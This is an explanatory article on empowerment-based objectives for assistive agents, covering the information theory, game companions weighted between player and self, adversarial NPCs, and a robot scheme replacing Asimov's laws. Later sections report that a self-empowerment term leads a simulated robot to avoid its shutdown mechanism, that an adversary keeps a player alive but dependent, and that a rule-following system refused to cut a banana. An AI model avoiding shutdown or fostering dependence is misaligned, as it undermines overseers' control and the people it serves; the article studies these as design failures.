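# Empowerment-based objectives for assistive AI that preserve human control

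## Empowerment as a measure of control

Empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent could influence what it will later perceive. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005 as a candidate for a general drive that might guide animals and robots when they have no particular task. Other researchers have since used it to design assistants (game characters, robots, coding tools) that act to preserve or increase the control of the person they serve.

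An assistant that has to guess what a person wants can guess wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for somebody who wants to reach C. A robot that tries to infer the goal mistakenly settles on B and opens the wrong door. A robot that considers the person's options opens both B and C, without needing to know which one the person wants. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

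A machine needs a numerical measure of "options" before it can act on the concept, and most of the theory is about how to calculate that measure.

### From a loop to a formula

In the perception-action loop, an agent reads its sensors and acts, and the action changes the world, which produces the next sensor reading. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) treats the path from an action to a later sensor reading as a communication channel in Claude Shannon's sense. The action is the message sent, the later reading is the message received, and the world may introduce errors between them. The more the reading reveals about which action the agent took, the more control the agent had over that reading.

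Mutual information puts a figure on this. Take the uncertainty about the reading S when one does not know the action A, and subtract the uncertainty that remains when one does:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

H is Shannon's entropy; a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information depends on the agent's habits. If an agent always takes the same action, that action conveys no information, so the mutual information is zero however responsive the world is. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any distribution over the available actions could yield, so it depends only on the agent's body and surroundings.

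Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor states. For a single action, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the first years of the field, write it as

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t)} I(A_t;\, S_{t+1})$$

and for a sequence of n actions Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, give

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\, S_{t+n})$$

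The horizon, n, is the number of future steps over which influence counts. In practice, researchers compute a separate empowerment value for each possible starting state, since a person in a corridor has different options from a person in a field. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) still gives almost the same definition.

The maximisation assumes that the agent can set its actions freely. A correlation between an agent's actions and what it then senses is not enough to show control, because a third factor may have caused both. Klyubin and colleagues compare the procedure to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty body that remains.

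Empowerment counts only the influence that an agent can perceive. *Empowerment* (2005), by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of a patient who can make a certain neuron fire. A neurosurgeon may notice the effect, but a patient who never perceives it gains no empowerment from it. Their other 2005 paper describes a grid-world experiment in which an agent can push a box. If the agent's sensor reports only its own position, its five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as if there were no box. If the sensor also reports the box's position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, although the agent's physical abilities have not changed. Someone therefore has to specify what the person using an assistant can perceive, and that specification changes what the assistant will do.

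### Two worked cases

If every action has a certain outcome, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the reading, so H(S|A) is zero and empowerment is the maximum of H(S). When the agent can tell k outcomes apart, that maximum is log₂ k, reached when all k are equally likely. Two outcomes give 1 bit and four give 2. A hundred buttons that all ring the same bell give only one outcome, so the empowerment is log₂ 1, which is zero. On an open grid where the agent may step in four directions or stay put, it can reach 5 cells in one step, for log₂ 5 or about 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 action sequences, but many end in the same cell. The agent can reach only 13 different cells, so the empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits.

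Now let the outcomes be unreliable. A person has a lever with two positions, one for a green lamp and one for a red lamp, and 10% of the time the wrong lamp comes on. By symmetry, the distribution that conveys most uses both positions equally often. Both lamps are then equally likely, so H(S) is 1 bit. Given the position of the lever, the uncertainty that remains is

$$H(S \mid A) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

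and the empowerment is about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A fault in one pull out of ten costs nearly half the control. At a fault rate of 50% the lamp has nothing to do with the lever, and the empowerment is zero.

An assistant can therefore raise empowerment either by adding new outcomes or by making existing ones more reliable. Repairing the lever adds 0.47 bits, close to the 0.58 bits that a third reliable lamp would add to a working lever. Larger noisy channels usually have no such shortcut, so researchers compute the capacity with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which starts with equal probabilities for all actions and repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose outcomes differ most from the average.

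### Having an option and using it

The even split between the lever's two positions is used to measure empowerment. It does not predict how the person will use the lever, and an agent that maximises its own empowerment doesn't follow such a distribution either. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate this with an agent near a cliff. At the edge, the agent could also reach the bottom by jumping, and this extra possible outcome increases its empowerment. Jumping would leave it with fewer options, because it would be broken or face a long climb. The agent therefore goes to the edge and does not jump. If its footing is uncertain, it stays a little way back because it might fall without choosing to. This behaviour requires a correct model of what happens to an agent that steps off.

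A separate rule, usually greedy maximisation, picks the action. For each available action, the agent predicts the next state and computes that state's empowerment, then takes the action with the highest value. Where an action might lead to several states, it averages over them. One could instead compute the empowerment of every state in the world and plan a route to the best, but Salge and Polani call this infeasible in general. An assistant can follow the greedy rule but score the states its actions lead to by human empowerment, the empowerment of the person it is helping.

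Klyubin and colleagues tried the greedy rule in 2008 on a standard control problem, a simulated pole hinged to the top of a cart. The controller could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. For each state that a push might lead to, it computed how much information ten further pushes (1,024 possible sequences) could convey to the angle of the pole. The controller kept the pole up without being given that goal. Past a critical angle, the pole falls whatever the controller does, and the empowerment there is zero. A pole leaning to one side while swinging back towards the vertical scored 0.07 bits higher than an upright one, but the controller had no way to reach such states and stay in them.

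The result is impressive for such a general rule, but in this problem the state that people want happens to be the state with the most options. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a maximiser will not seek out a desired state that lacks high empowerment, so this controller would not help someone who wanted the pole laid flat.

### How far ahead to look

Salge and Polani call the horizon the central free parameter of the whole computation. The 2005 maze experiment of Klyubin and colleagues shows why. In a maze of 10 by 10 cells, one-step empowerment ranges from 1 to 2.32 bits and registers only the walls right next to the agent, so that a small closed room can score as well as an open field. At ten steps the range is 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and the cells with high values are roughly those with a short average distance to the rest of the maze. A purely local calculation has picked up something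 about the layout as a whole. (A change just beyond the horizon would still escape it.)

Empowerment stops distinguishing between states when the horizon is much longer. With a hundred steps, an agent in such a maze could get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, about 6.64 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful agent finds no structure in the world to act on. Long horizons also take more computation, since five actions per step give 5ⁿ sequences over n steps, nearly ten million at n = 10.

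The choice of horizon also matters for an assistant. A robot that protects human empowerment over a few steps might stop a bullet or prevent a fall into a pit, but Salge and Polani concede that it would need a much longer horizon to account for things that are unwelcome now and beneficial later. They compare these to environmental laws, which restrict what people may do today to limit long-term damage. Over a short horizon, such a restriction counts only as a loss of empowerment.

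The formulas above also fix each sequence of actions in advance, whereas people observe what happens as they act. Capdepuy later worked out a closed-loop version in which the agent can respond to what it senses along the way, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats that version as the right starting point. Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that feedback would change little in most scenarios while requiring far more computation.

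### Potential control and actual control

Channel capacity counts every option a person has, whether or not they use it. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) instead use effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the actions the person tends to take and later states, without maximising over ways of acting. With the faulty lever, somebody who chooses green nine times out of ten still has an empowerment of 0.53 bits, but an effective empowerment of only about 0.21 bits. Somebody who always chooses green has an effective empowerment of zero.

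Their objective adds this quantity up over time:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the robot, which determine how each chooses actions in each state. The human's action is a^H, and s⁺ is a state a random number of steps in the future. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, replaces a fixed horizon. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead s⁺ tends to be and the more weight later steps have in the sum.

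Effective empowerment is attractive because a learning system can estimate it from observed behaviour, without working out what the person could have done instead. Maximising it also directs help towards the sort of thing the person does. But it gives little weight to options held in reserve. A fire exit that nobody uses adds to the empowerment of the people in a building but almost nothing to their effective empowerment, so an assistant that maximises effective empowerment has little reason to keep the exit clear.

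### Goal inference, and two questions

The main alternative to empowerment is goal inference, in which the assistant estimates a person's goal from their behaviour and then helps them achieve it. This is formalised as an assistance game, where the person and the assistant maximise the same reward function but only the person knows its parameters. The assistant has to learn them from the person's actions, often by inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a reward function that would explain those actions. When the inference succeeds, the assistant can pursue the person's goal directly. It can fail because people act against their own goals, change them or don't know them, or because the true goal is missing from the list of candidates. Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated grid where an assistant moves heavy blocks away from a simulated person. When the person was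 boxed in at the centre and there were two candidate goals, one of them correct, both approaches always succeeded, but goal inference took 2.57 steps on average and empowerment took 4.8. When the true goal was missing from the list, goal inference succeeded 55% of the time and empowerment still succeeded every time. These results suggest that empowerment is useful when goals are many or hard to list, but slower than goal inference when the person's goal is obvious.

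The designer of an empowerment-based assistant has to decide whose control it maximises. The original theory concerned one agent and its own options, but an assistant shares a world with the person it helps and usually with other people. Salge and colleagues report settings in which one agent can gain empowerment only by reducing another's. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), maximise a sum that includes both the companion's empowerment and the player's. Some later work replaces channel capacity with measures based on the goals that people could reach.

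The other question is whether an assistant ought to aim for a high score. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues summarized their principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", a hypothesis about what serves an agent acting on its own behalf. Because an assistant acts on behalf of someone else, it needs a reason to care about that person's options.

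## A game companion that maximises its own and the player's control

In 2016 Guckelsberger and colleagues supplied such a reason by writing it into the machine's objective. Their machine was a video game companion, a computer-controlled non-player character (NPC) that helps the player. Most companions follow scripts that list the situations a designer expects and a response to each. Scripts tend to fail in situations the designer did not foresee, which become more common as developers use software to generate levels or even whole games. Other researchers had built companions that infer the player's intentions, but somebody still had to define the value of each outcome in advance. Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted a single policy that could support a player in any game, including one whose rules change.

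### The companion duties

In an earlier study of companions, one player complained that a companion headed for the exit before helping. Players seem to expect more of companions than of other NPCs, and Guckelsberger and colleagues proposed three duties that they thought companions should have in many kinds of game.

The first, player integrity, is to "Ensure that the player can continue playing the game. Act against any limiting force." The second, support, is to "Support and do not hinder the player in achieving their goals". It also includes maintaining operational proximity, which means to "act towards states where you can support the player". The third, companion integrity, is to "Secure your own existence and ability to act", so that the companion can support the player in the long term.

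Operational proximity means being able to affect the player, whether or not one is physically near. Guckelsberger and colleagues imagine a companion that can operate computer terminals but cannot fight. It might help most by staying at a distant terminal, where it could unlock doors or trap the player's enemies.

The duties form a hierarchy, with the player's survival at the top. None is tied to a particular goal, such as collecting treasure, because the authors thought goal-specific duties would make the companion less adaptable. They used the duties to choose the weights in the companion's objective and to judge its behaviour afterwards, but did not state them in the program itself.

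### Three terms and their weights

Coupled empowerment maximisation (CEM) means choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of three expected empowerments. In slightly simplified notation, the companion's policy in state s is

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\Big(\alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{P}\mid a]+\alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{T}\mid a]+\alpha_C\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{C}\mid a]\Big)$$

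where a is one of the companion's possible actions and each α is a weight that the designer sets. The expectations average over the ways the game might continue, since the companion can't know what the player will do.

𝔈ᴾ is the player's empowerment. The hypothesis is that raising it helps the player with whatever goals they have. 𝔈ᶜ is the companion's own empowerment, which gives it a reason to stay alive and mobile. 𝔈ᵀ is the transfer empowerment, the channel capacity from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. A companion shut in a distant room does the player no harm, but its transfer empowerment is zero, so this term gives it a reason to go where its actions could affect what the player senses.

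Transfer empowerment measures how much influence the companion has over the player, not whether the player welcomes it. A companion standing behind the player with a loaded gun has high transfer empowerment because it could shoot the player. Only the term for the player's own empowerment gives the companion a reason to use its influence for the player's benefit.

In each round, the player moves first, then the companion, then any enemies. To score an action, the companion simulates the action and the enemies' reactions, then computes the player's empowerment in each state where the player might move next. It then simulates the player's possible responses and, in each state where it would act next, computes its own empowerment and its transfer empowerment to the player. The action's score is the sum of these three terms, with each value weighted by the probability of its state.

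The horizon is two turns of the agent whose actions are being measured, with everybody else's turns in between. Characters in the test game had six possible actions: moving in four directions, shooting or idling. The companion therefore had to compare 36 two-action sequences for each empowerment value in each possible state.

Guckelsberger and colleagues gave the player's empowerment a weight of 0.5, the transfer empowerment from companion to player 0.3, and the companion's own empowerment 0.2. They report that they chose these values by experiment to reflect the hierarchy of duties, and that the same values worked in every scenario.

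Each character sensed its own position, orientation and health, and the identity and relative position of any other character within two cells. The player also sensed whether the game was running, won or lost. Because the companion could not sense the player's health, an injury to the player did not register in the companion's own empowerment. The authors note that a companion that maximised only its own empowerment would have been strictly egocentric.

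Invented numbers can show how the companion uses the sum to resolve a conflict. Suppose one enemy threatens the player and another threatens the companion. The companion can either shoot the player's attacker or flee.

| Action | Player empowerment | Companion-to-player transfer | Companion empowerment | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
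| Shoot | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Flee | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.91 | 2.47 |

With the published weights, shooting scores 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.6 and fleeing scores 0.25 + 0.06 + 0.6 = 0.91, so the companion shoots. If the designer raises the companion's weight to 0.8 and sets the other two at 0.1, fleeing scores 2.47 and shooting 1.5, so the companion flees. If the other two weights keep their ratio of five to three, the choice switches when the companion's share of the total weight passes about 0.45. The same formula can therefore produce a companion that defends the player or one that abandons them, depending on the weights.

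### A rescue, and the problem of health points

Guckelsberger and colleagues tested the companion in a small dungeon crawler, a game in which the player moves through rooms and corridors, fights enemies and tries to reach a goal. The enemies always chased or shot at the nearest opposing character. The researchers built scenarios to test each duty, observed the companion's behaviour, and mapped how the empowerment values changed with its position.

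In the rescue scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player and the companion is facing the enemy. The player's empowerment would fall to zero if they died, because a dead player can't influence anything. The companion kills the enemy as long as the weight on the player's empowerment is above zero, whatever the other two weights are, and would do so even if the enemy posed no danger to the companion. The map of player empowerment has high values where the companion faces the enemy at close range, and where it would block the bullet by standing between the enemy and the player. Values are lower where the companion faces the player, because it might then shoot them.

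At first the companion protected the player only if it looked more steps ahead than the player had health points. In most games, a character with one health point left runs and shoots as well as one with full health, but dies at the next hit. Guckelsberger and colleagues contrast this with animals, whose abilities decline as their health does. If the player had three health points and the companion looked two steps ahead, none of the futures it considered reduced the player's options, so it had no reason to intervene.

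Their repair, health-performance consistency, makes actions less reliable as health falls:

$$\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)=\gamma\,p(s'\mid s,a)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}[s'=s_{\text{idle}}],\qquad \gamma=\frac{h}{h_{\max}}$$

Here h is the character's current health and s_idle is the state that would follow if the character did nothing. The indicator **1** equals one for that state and zero for any other. If the character has three of its four health points, any action has a one-in-four chance of having no effect.

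In an invented example, a character can only step forward or idle. At full health, its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. This falls to about 0.56 bits with three of its four health points, 0.32 with two and 0.14 with one. Without the repair, it would stay at 1 bit until the character died. The first hit now causes a large loss that shows up even over a very short horizon, and in the rescue scenario the companion began to protect the player from injury as well as death.

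The paper describes health-performance consistency as a heuristic for companions with a short horizon. Looking further ahead instead would take more computation and, the paper suggests, might make the companion overcautious. The heuristic does make the method somewhat less general. The paper criticises an earlier approach to NPC motivation for relying on what particular sensor readings mean, which makes that approach unsuitable for games that change. Health-performance consistency also relies on such a meaning, since somebody has to identify the number that stands for health.

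### Following the player without getting in the way

In the corridor scenario, the player walks from one room to another through a narrow passage. The companion has less empowerment in the corridor, where it can't go north or south, than in the middle of a room. If it maximised only its own empowerment, it would go to the middle of its room and stay there while the player left.

The transfer term corrects this. Once the player has left, few of the companion's actions can affect what the player perceives, so staying behind scores badly. With a transfer weight of 0.3 or more and the other settings at their defaults, the companion followed the player through the corridor. The published weight is right at the minimum for this scenario.

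A companion standing directly beside the player blocks one of the player's moves, which lowers the player's empowerment, and the player blocks the companion in turn. If the companion maximised only its own empowerment and the player's, the two characters would tend to drift apart. The transfer term keeps the companion nearby, and the combined score is highest when it stands diagonally next to the player, off the lines along which the player moves. From there the companion went ahead of the player or followed, and it avoided blocking them whenever it could.

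The same scenario exposed a second fault. When the companion averaged over the player's possible responses, it treated them all as equally likely, including shooting the companion. Its expected empowerment was therefore low anywhere in the player's line of fire, so it might flee from the player it was meant to help.

Guckelsberger and colleagues responded with a trust function, which removes certain player actions from the average. An action a stays in the trusted set A*_P under this condition:

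$$a\in A_P^{*}\iff\neg\big(p(s''\mid s',a)>\tau\ \wedge\ \mathfrak{E}^{C}(s'')=0\ \wedge\ \mathfrak{E}^{C}(s')>0\big)$$

The states s′ and s″ come before and after the player's action, and τ is a probability threshold. The function excludes an action if the probability that it reduces the companion's empowerment from a positive value to zero is above τ. The companion compares the two states because an enemy could also have killed it, and the function should exclude an action only if the action itself causes the death. The function keeps actions with a small chance of killing the companion, since they might benefit the player a great deal.

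The function applies only when a single action could kill the companion. A shot that would only wound it remains in the average. Trust also affects only the averaging over the player's next move. It does not affect the calculation of each empowerment value, which looks further ahead, and the authors say that later versions should extend coordination to that step.

They regard only this second repair, which they call coordination in anticipation, as strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. A companion with a long enough horizon would foresee that repeated injuries kill the player, so it wouldn't need health-performance consistency. A longer horizon doesn't help with trust, because the companion would still assume that the player might shoot it for no reason, and would consider more futures in which that happens.

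"Strictly necessary" is a strong claim for this evidence, because two supportive behaviours, the rescue and the walk through the corridor, emerged without the trust function. The paper's larger point, that a companion needs a reasonable model of the person it supports, is more convincing. The paper proposes a graded version of trust, in which the companion would treat an action as more likely the more it raised empowerment, and also suggests learning from play how players actually act.

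### When both are in danger

In the hardest scenario, one enemy threatens the companion while another threatens the player. Two versions differ only in the player's health.

If the player can survive a hit, the companion first escapes from its own enemy and lets the player take the shot. It then kills the player's attacker before the attacker can kill the player. The companion and the remaining enemy follow each other around until the companion kills that enemy too. If the player has only one health point left, so that a hit would be fatal, the companion sacrifices itself to save the player. It does so with the default weights and with player weights above 0.5.

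The weights explain the difference fairly well. Transfer empowerment needs both characters alive, so it falls to zero if either dies. The choice between the two deaths then depends on 0.5 times the player's empowerment against 0.2 times the companion's, which favours saving the player. If the player would only be wounded, the player term loses part of its value, whereas the companion's death would reduce both of the other terms to zero.

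This is reasonable behaviour, but it doesn't follow a strict ranking of the duties. Player integrity comes first and covers any force that limits the player, including a wound once health-performance consistency is in place. The companion let the player be wounded to save itself. A weighted sum allows a large loss under a lower duty to outweigh a small loss under a higher one.

Guckelsberger and colleagues also suggest a strict order, in which the companion would choose primarily by the player's empowerment, then by transfer empowerment and then by its own. That would remove the need to find weights, but the companion would presumably die to prevent a minor injury to the player, who would then face the next enemy alone. With a horizon of two steps, its calculation might not include that later harm at all. Their other suggestion is to keep the weights and tune them automatically by having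 a general game-playing program play the game many times.

The evidence in all these scenarios is qualitative. The authors designed the situations, modified the formula where it failed, and settled on weights that worked across the same situations. This shows that one setting can produce all the behaviours they were looking for, but it is much weaker evidence of how the companion would behave in a game they had not tried. They acknowledge that the exact weights might not carry over. They also warn that the companion may surprise its designers, who might have to forbid some actions if a game has to be predictable.

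### More agents, and a change of sign

CEM had appeared in a more general form earlier in 2016. Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, defined it for any number of agents:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\Big(\alpha_1\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{1}\mid a]\pm\alpha_2\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{2}\mid a]\pm\dots\pm\alpha_n\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{n}\mid a]\Big)$$

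Agent 1 makes the choice, and its own term is always positive. The term for every other agent is positive if agent 1 should support that agent and negative if agent 1 should hinder it. This version lacks the transfer term that the authors added for the game companion. With two agents and a plus sign, it reduces to α times the other agent's expected empowerment plus (1 − α) times agent 1's own.

Computation grows exponentially with the number of agents, although the authors consider this manageable if each agent takes only a few others into account. *Accelerating Empowerment With UTC Tree Search* later adapted a search method to approximate empowerment with less computation in discrete games without chance events.

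The general version dealt with art and music made by several agents together, where the authors saw a use for hindrance. A painting teacher, for example, may forbid certain techniques for a while so that the students master the others. The authors call this positive antagonism, as opposed to negative antagonism, where the restriction is permanent and does harm. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two. An agent would have to know how long to keep a restriction in place, which the authors expect to be difficult under uncertainty. For work with people, they therefore suggest minimising the partner's empowerment as a shortcut, which leaves nothing in the objective to end the restriction.

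They predicted, without running an experiment, what this version would do in three existing systems. Drawing Apprentice, a program that takes turns with a person on a virtual canvas, might limit the person to thick brushes or show the canvas only in greyscale. Shimon, a robot that plays the marimba alongside a pianist, might play a tune that leaves the pianist many possible responses. In Curious Whispers, a group of robots that listen to one another's tunes, a hostile robot might make so much noise that the others could no longer tell the notes apart. The greyscale canvas and the noise would lower empowerment only by limiting perception.

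In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius turned the companion into an adversary by giving the player's empowerment a negative weight. They weighted the NPC's own empowerment at 0.5, the player's at −0.5, and the transfer empowerment from NPC to player at 0.1, with a horizon of three steps. They controlled the player themselves and watched how the NPC reacted as they changed the levels and the characters' abilities.

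In the first experiment, a wall with narrow gaps divided an arena in two. An NPC with the default weights and a ranged weapon stayed in its own half, where it had room to move, and shot the player if the player entered. The researchers call this type an opportunist. When they set the player's weight to −1 and the NPC's own weight to almost zero, the NPC chased and shot at the player, even though this reduced its own freedom of movement. They call this type a daredevil.

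The second experiment used a platform surrounded by lava, which takes one health point from a character for every turn spent in it. An NPC that could only move came close and blocked the player. Once it could push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every way back. The ability to heal the player was then added to test whether an adversary would ever use it. The NPC still pushed the player into the lava, but healed them when they were close to death, leaving them alive but too weak to reach the platform. This raised the NPC's own empowerment, because it could control a living player, while keeping the player's empowerment low. When its own empowerment was given less weight, the NPC let the player die.

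An observer who saw only the healing would take the NPC for a helper. Both designs give positive weights to the NPC's own empowerment and its transfer empowerment, and they differ only in the sign of the player term. A companion therefore also gains from having a player to influence. If a designer set the player term too low, or computed it from a poor model of what the player can do, the companion could keep the player safe but dependent.

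The third experiment demonstrated operational proximity over a distance, which the 2016 scenarios had not. The player walked past turrets, automatic weapons that fired when somebody stepped on triggers in another part of the level. The NPC stepped on the right trigger each time and waited between triggers while the player was between turrets. The NPC could not see the damage, so its own empowerment did not indicate which trigger to use, but the player's empowerment and the transfer empowerment did. As the player neared the goal, the NPC left the triggers to attack directly. When it had only half its health, it instead kept its distance and shot from where it was.

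The adversary shared the early companion's weakness of treating all of the player's actions as equally likely. When it could fly over the lava, it treated the player as just as likely to follow it into the lava as to stay on the platform. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest that the NPC should instead model the player as trying to maximise their own empowerment. They doubt that it should assume the player is always hostile, because most players would rather avoid an adversary unless fighting it helps them win.

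### Measuring support

Observations like these can show that an NPC does something recognisable, but not how much it helps or hinders a player over many games. *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, an Aalto University master's thesis advised by Guckelsberger, set out to measure this. The player was a program using Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations of the game. It played alongside three CEM agents with different weights, on 120 maps and under varying rules. The thesis reports 39,240 runs, with an NPC that acted at random for comparison.

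The thesis confirms that CEM can hinder a player, who scored fewer points with the weights meant to produce an adversary than with the random NPC. The weights also affected how the player and the NPC interacted, changing how often each chose particular actions. Supportive behaviour did not emerge, so the thesis provides no evidence for the claim that started this line of work, that CEM produces a companion.

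This doesn't refute the 2016 scenarios, in which the player faced an immediate threat or obstacle and the authors judged whether the companion's response fulfilled a duty. In the thesis, helping had to affect the final score in a different game, with a computer player whose needs may differ from a person's. But Guckelsberger and colleagues hypothesised in 2016 that the principle would carry over to a wide range of games and genres, and this is the sort of test that hypothesis needed to pass.

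Hindering a player may be easier than helping one when the measure ignores goals. Blocking the only corridor hurts nearly any player, while opening a second one helps only a player who has some use for it. In 2018 the authors expected sensible behaviour only in games where progress towards the goal gives the player more options and influence. They believed most games work this way, because players gather resources, weapons and units as they advance.

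However, this objective can fail at the end of a game. If the game stops when the player reaches the goal, the player's later actions have no effect, so a plain calculation assigns winning zero empowerment, the same as dying. A companion that predicted this would have a reason to keep the player from winning, unless the designer scored victory differently.

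## A robot guided by three kinds of empowerment instead of Asimov's laws

Guckelsberger and colleagues designed their companion for small game worlds whose rules it already knew. Salge, who worked on it, had joined Polani and Cornelius Glackin in 2014 to outline a similar scheme for robots. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani developed that scheme for robots that share homes and workplaces with people. Because such robots will meet situations nobody planned for, they looked for general guidelines that would let a robot set new goals, choose between several ways of doing the same job, and keep people safe without depending on an emergency stop. Stopping can itself do harm, for example if the robot is holding up a heavy load.

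The best-known guidelines of this kind are the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov introduced in a 1942 short story. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov thought much the same requirements apply to any tool, which should be safe, do what its user wants and not break. Salge and Polani shared these aims but didn't want a robot to have to interpret sentences.

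### The trouble with rules in words

In 2017 robots understood little natural language. A robot also perceives the world very differently from a person, so it is hard to connect a word like "harm" to the robot's sensor readings. Salge and Polani argue that language would remain ambiguous even if robots understood it better. Courts argue about what counts as harm, and people have debated the short amendments to the US constitution for decades. The Second Law is especially demanding because the robot would have to interpret any order anyone might give.

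The objection about comprehension is now much weaker. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) gave written rules to a model that interprets images and text, and asked it whether instructions would break them. The model's judgements matched people's 85.1% of the time when the rules were Asimov's laws, and 83.6% of the time when it had no rules and was asked only whether an instruction was undesirable. The model could already recognise most harmful instructions without the laws, and adding them raised its agreement with people only slightly.

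Ambiguity remains a problem. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a robot strictly following the First Law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. They had a language model amend the laws to cover such cases, and agreement with people fell to between 81.5% and 83.3%. In a live test with different rules, their system objected to cutting a banana because one rule protected fragile items.

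### Three channels between a person and a robot

Salge and Polani replace the laws with three channel capacities, which differ in whose actions and whose sensors they connect.

| Quantity | Channel | Intended effect | Nearest law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Person's actions to person's sensors | The robot protects the person and keeps out of their way | First |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Person's actions to robot's sensors | The robot stays where the person can affect it, and reacts reliably | Second |
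| Robot empowerment | Robot's actions to robot's sensors | The robot preserves itself | Third |

For a horizon of three steps, the transfer term is

$$\mathfrak{E}^{H\to R}(r)=\max_{p(a^h_t,\,a^h_{t+1},\,a^h_{t+2})} I(A^h_t,A^h_{t+1},A^h_{t+2};\,S_{t+3}\mid r)$$

where Aʰ stands for the person's actions, S for the robot's sensor reading and r for the state of the world at the start. Replacing S with the person's own sensor reading gives human empowerment. Replacing the person's actions with the robot's gives robot empowerment.

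Human empowerment and robot empowerment serve the same purposes here as in the game companion, which protected the player and itself. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge recalls an Asimov story in which robots put people in some kind of safe containers. A ban on harm might permit this, but the confinement would remove most of the people's empowerment. The match with the Second Law is the loosest, because the transfer term does not represent orders.

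Salge and Polani do not claim that these quantities fully account for ethical robot behaviour, or that they would reproduce exactly what the Three Laws require. They treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to whatever job the robot has. Limiting the claim this way is sensible because none of the three quantities distinguishes a resident opening their front door from a burglar opening it.

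### A robot that avoids its own off switch

In an earlier experiment, Leu and colleagues (2013) used a physical robot that followed a person while trying to keep its own empowerment high. The robot kept away from walls and avoided a narrow passage. The researchers had hard-coded it to follow the person, and their model of its surroundings did not include the person's behaviour.

Salge and Polani simulated a simpler version that did include the person. The robot moves around a flat area with obstacles, and a safety mechanism shuts it down whenever it is within a set distance of the person. Salge and Polani used 2,000 random trajectories to predict where the person might go in the next three steps, then mapped the robot's empowerment at each position it could occupy.

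The robot's empowerment is zero inside the shutdown distance and low just outside it, since the person might step forward and switch the robot off. Improving only the simulation's model of the person changed the empowerment map. When the model predicted that the person would head for the upper left, the area of low empowerment shifted that way and its edges became sharper. The robot could then stay fairly close on the opposite side without losing as much control.

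A robot that maximised only its own empowerment would therefore avoid people, much as the game companion avoided a player who might shoot it. Salge and Polani note that it might approach someone who could repair it, but would otherwise tend to move away. Later work on shutdown has to deal with this safety problem, because self-preservation gives the robot a reason to avoid the shutdown mechanism that protects the person.

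### Blocking a laser

The simulation of human empowerment adds a laser beam that blocks the person's way. The beam doesn't affect the robot, which can block it with its body. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands near the right-hand wall, where it blocks the beam so the person can pass. Human empowerment is low when the robot is right beside the person, in their way.

Blocking the beam has a pronounced advantage only when the person is close to it. If they are too far away to reach the beam within the horizon, blocking it gives them no new options. The robot would therefore help at about the right moment without estimating whether the person wants to cross.

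Farther from the person, the map is flat because the robot's position makes no difference to what the person can do. A robot there that compared only its next few positions would have no reason to come and help. One that could plan a route to the best position on the map would go to the wall. Salge and Polani infer the behaviour from the map, so the simulation shows where helping would score well but not how the robot would get there.

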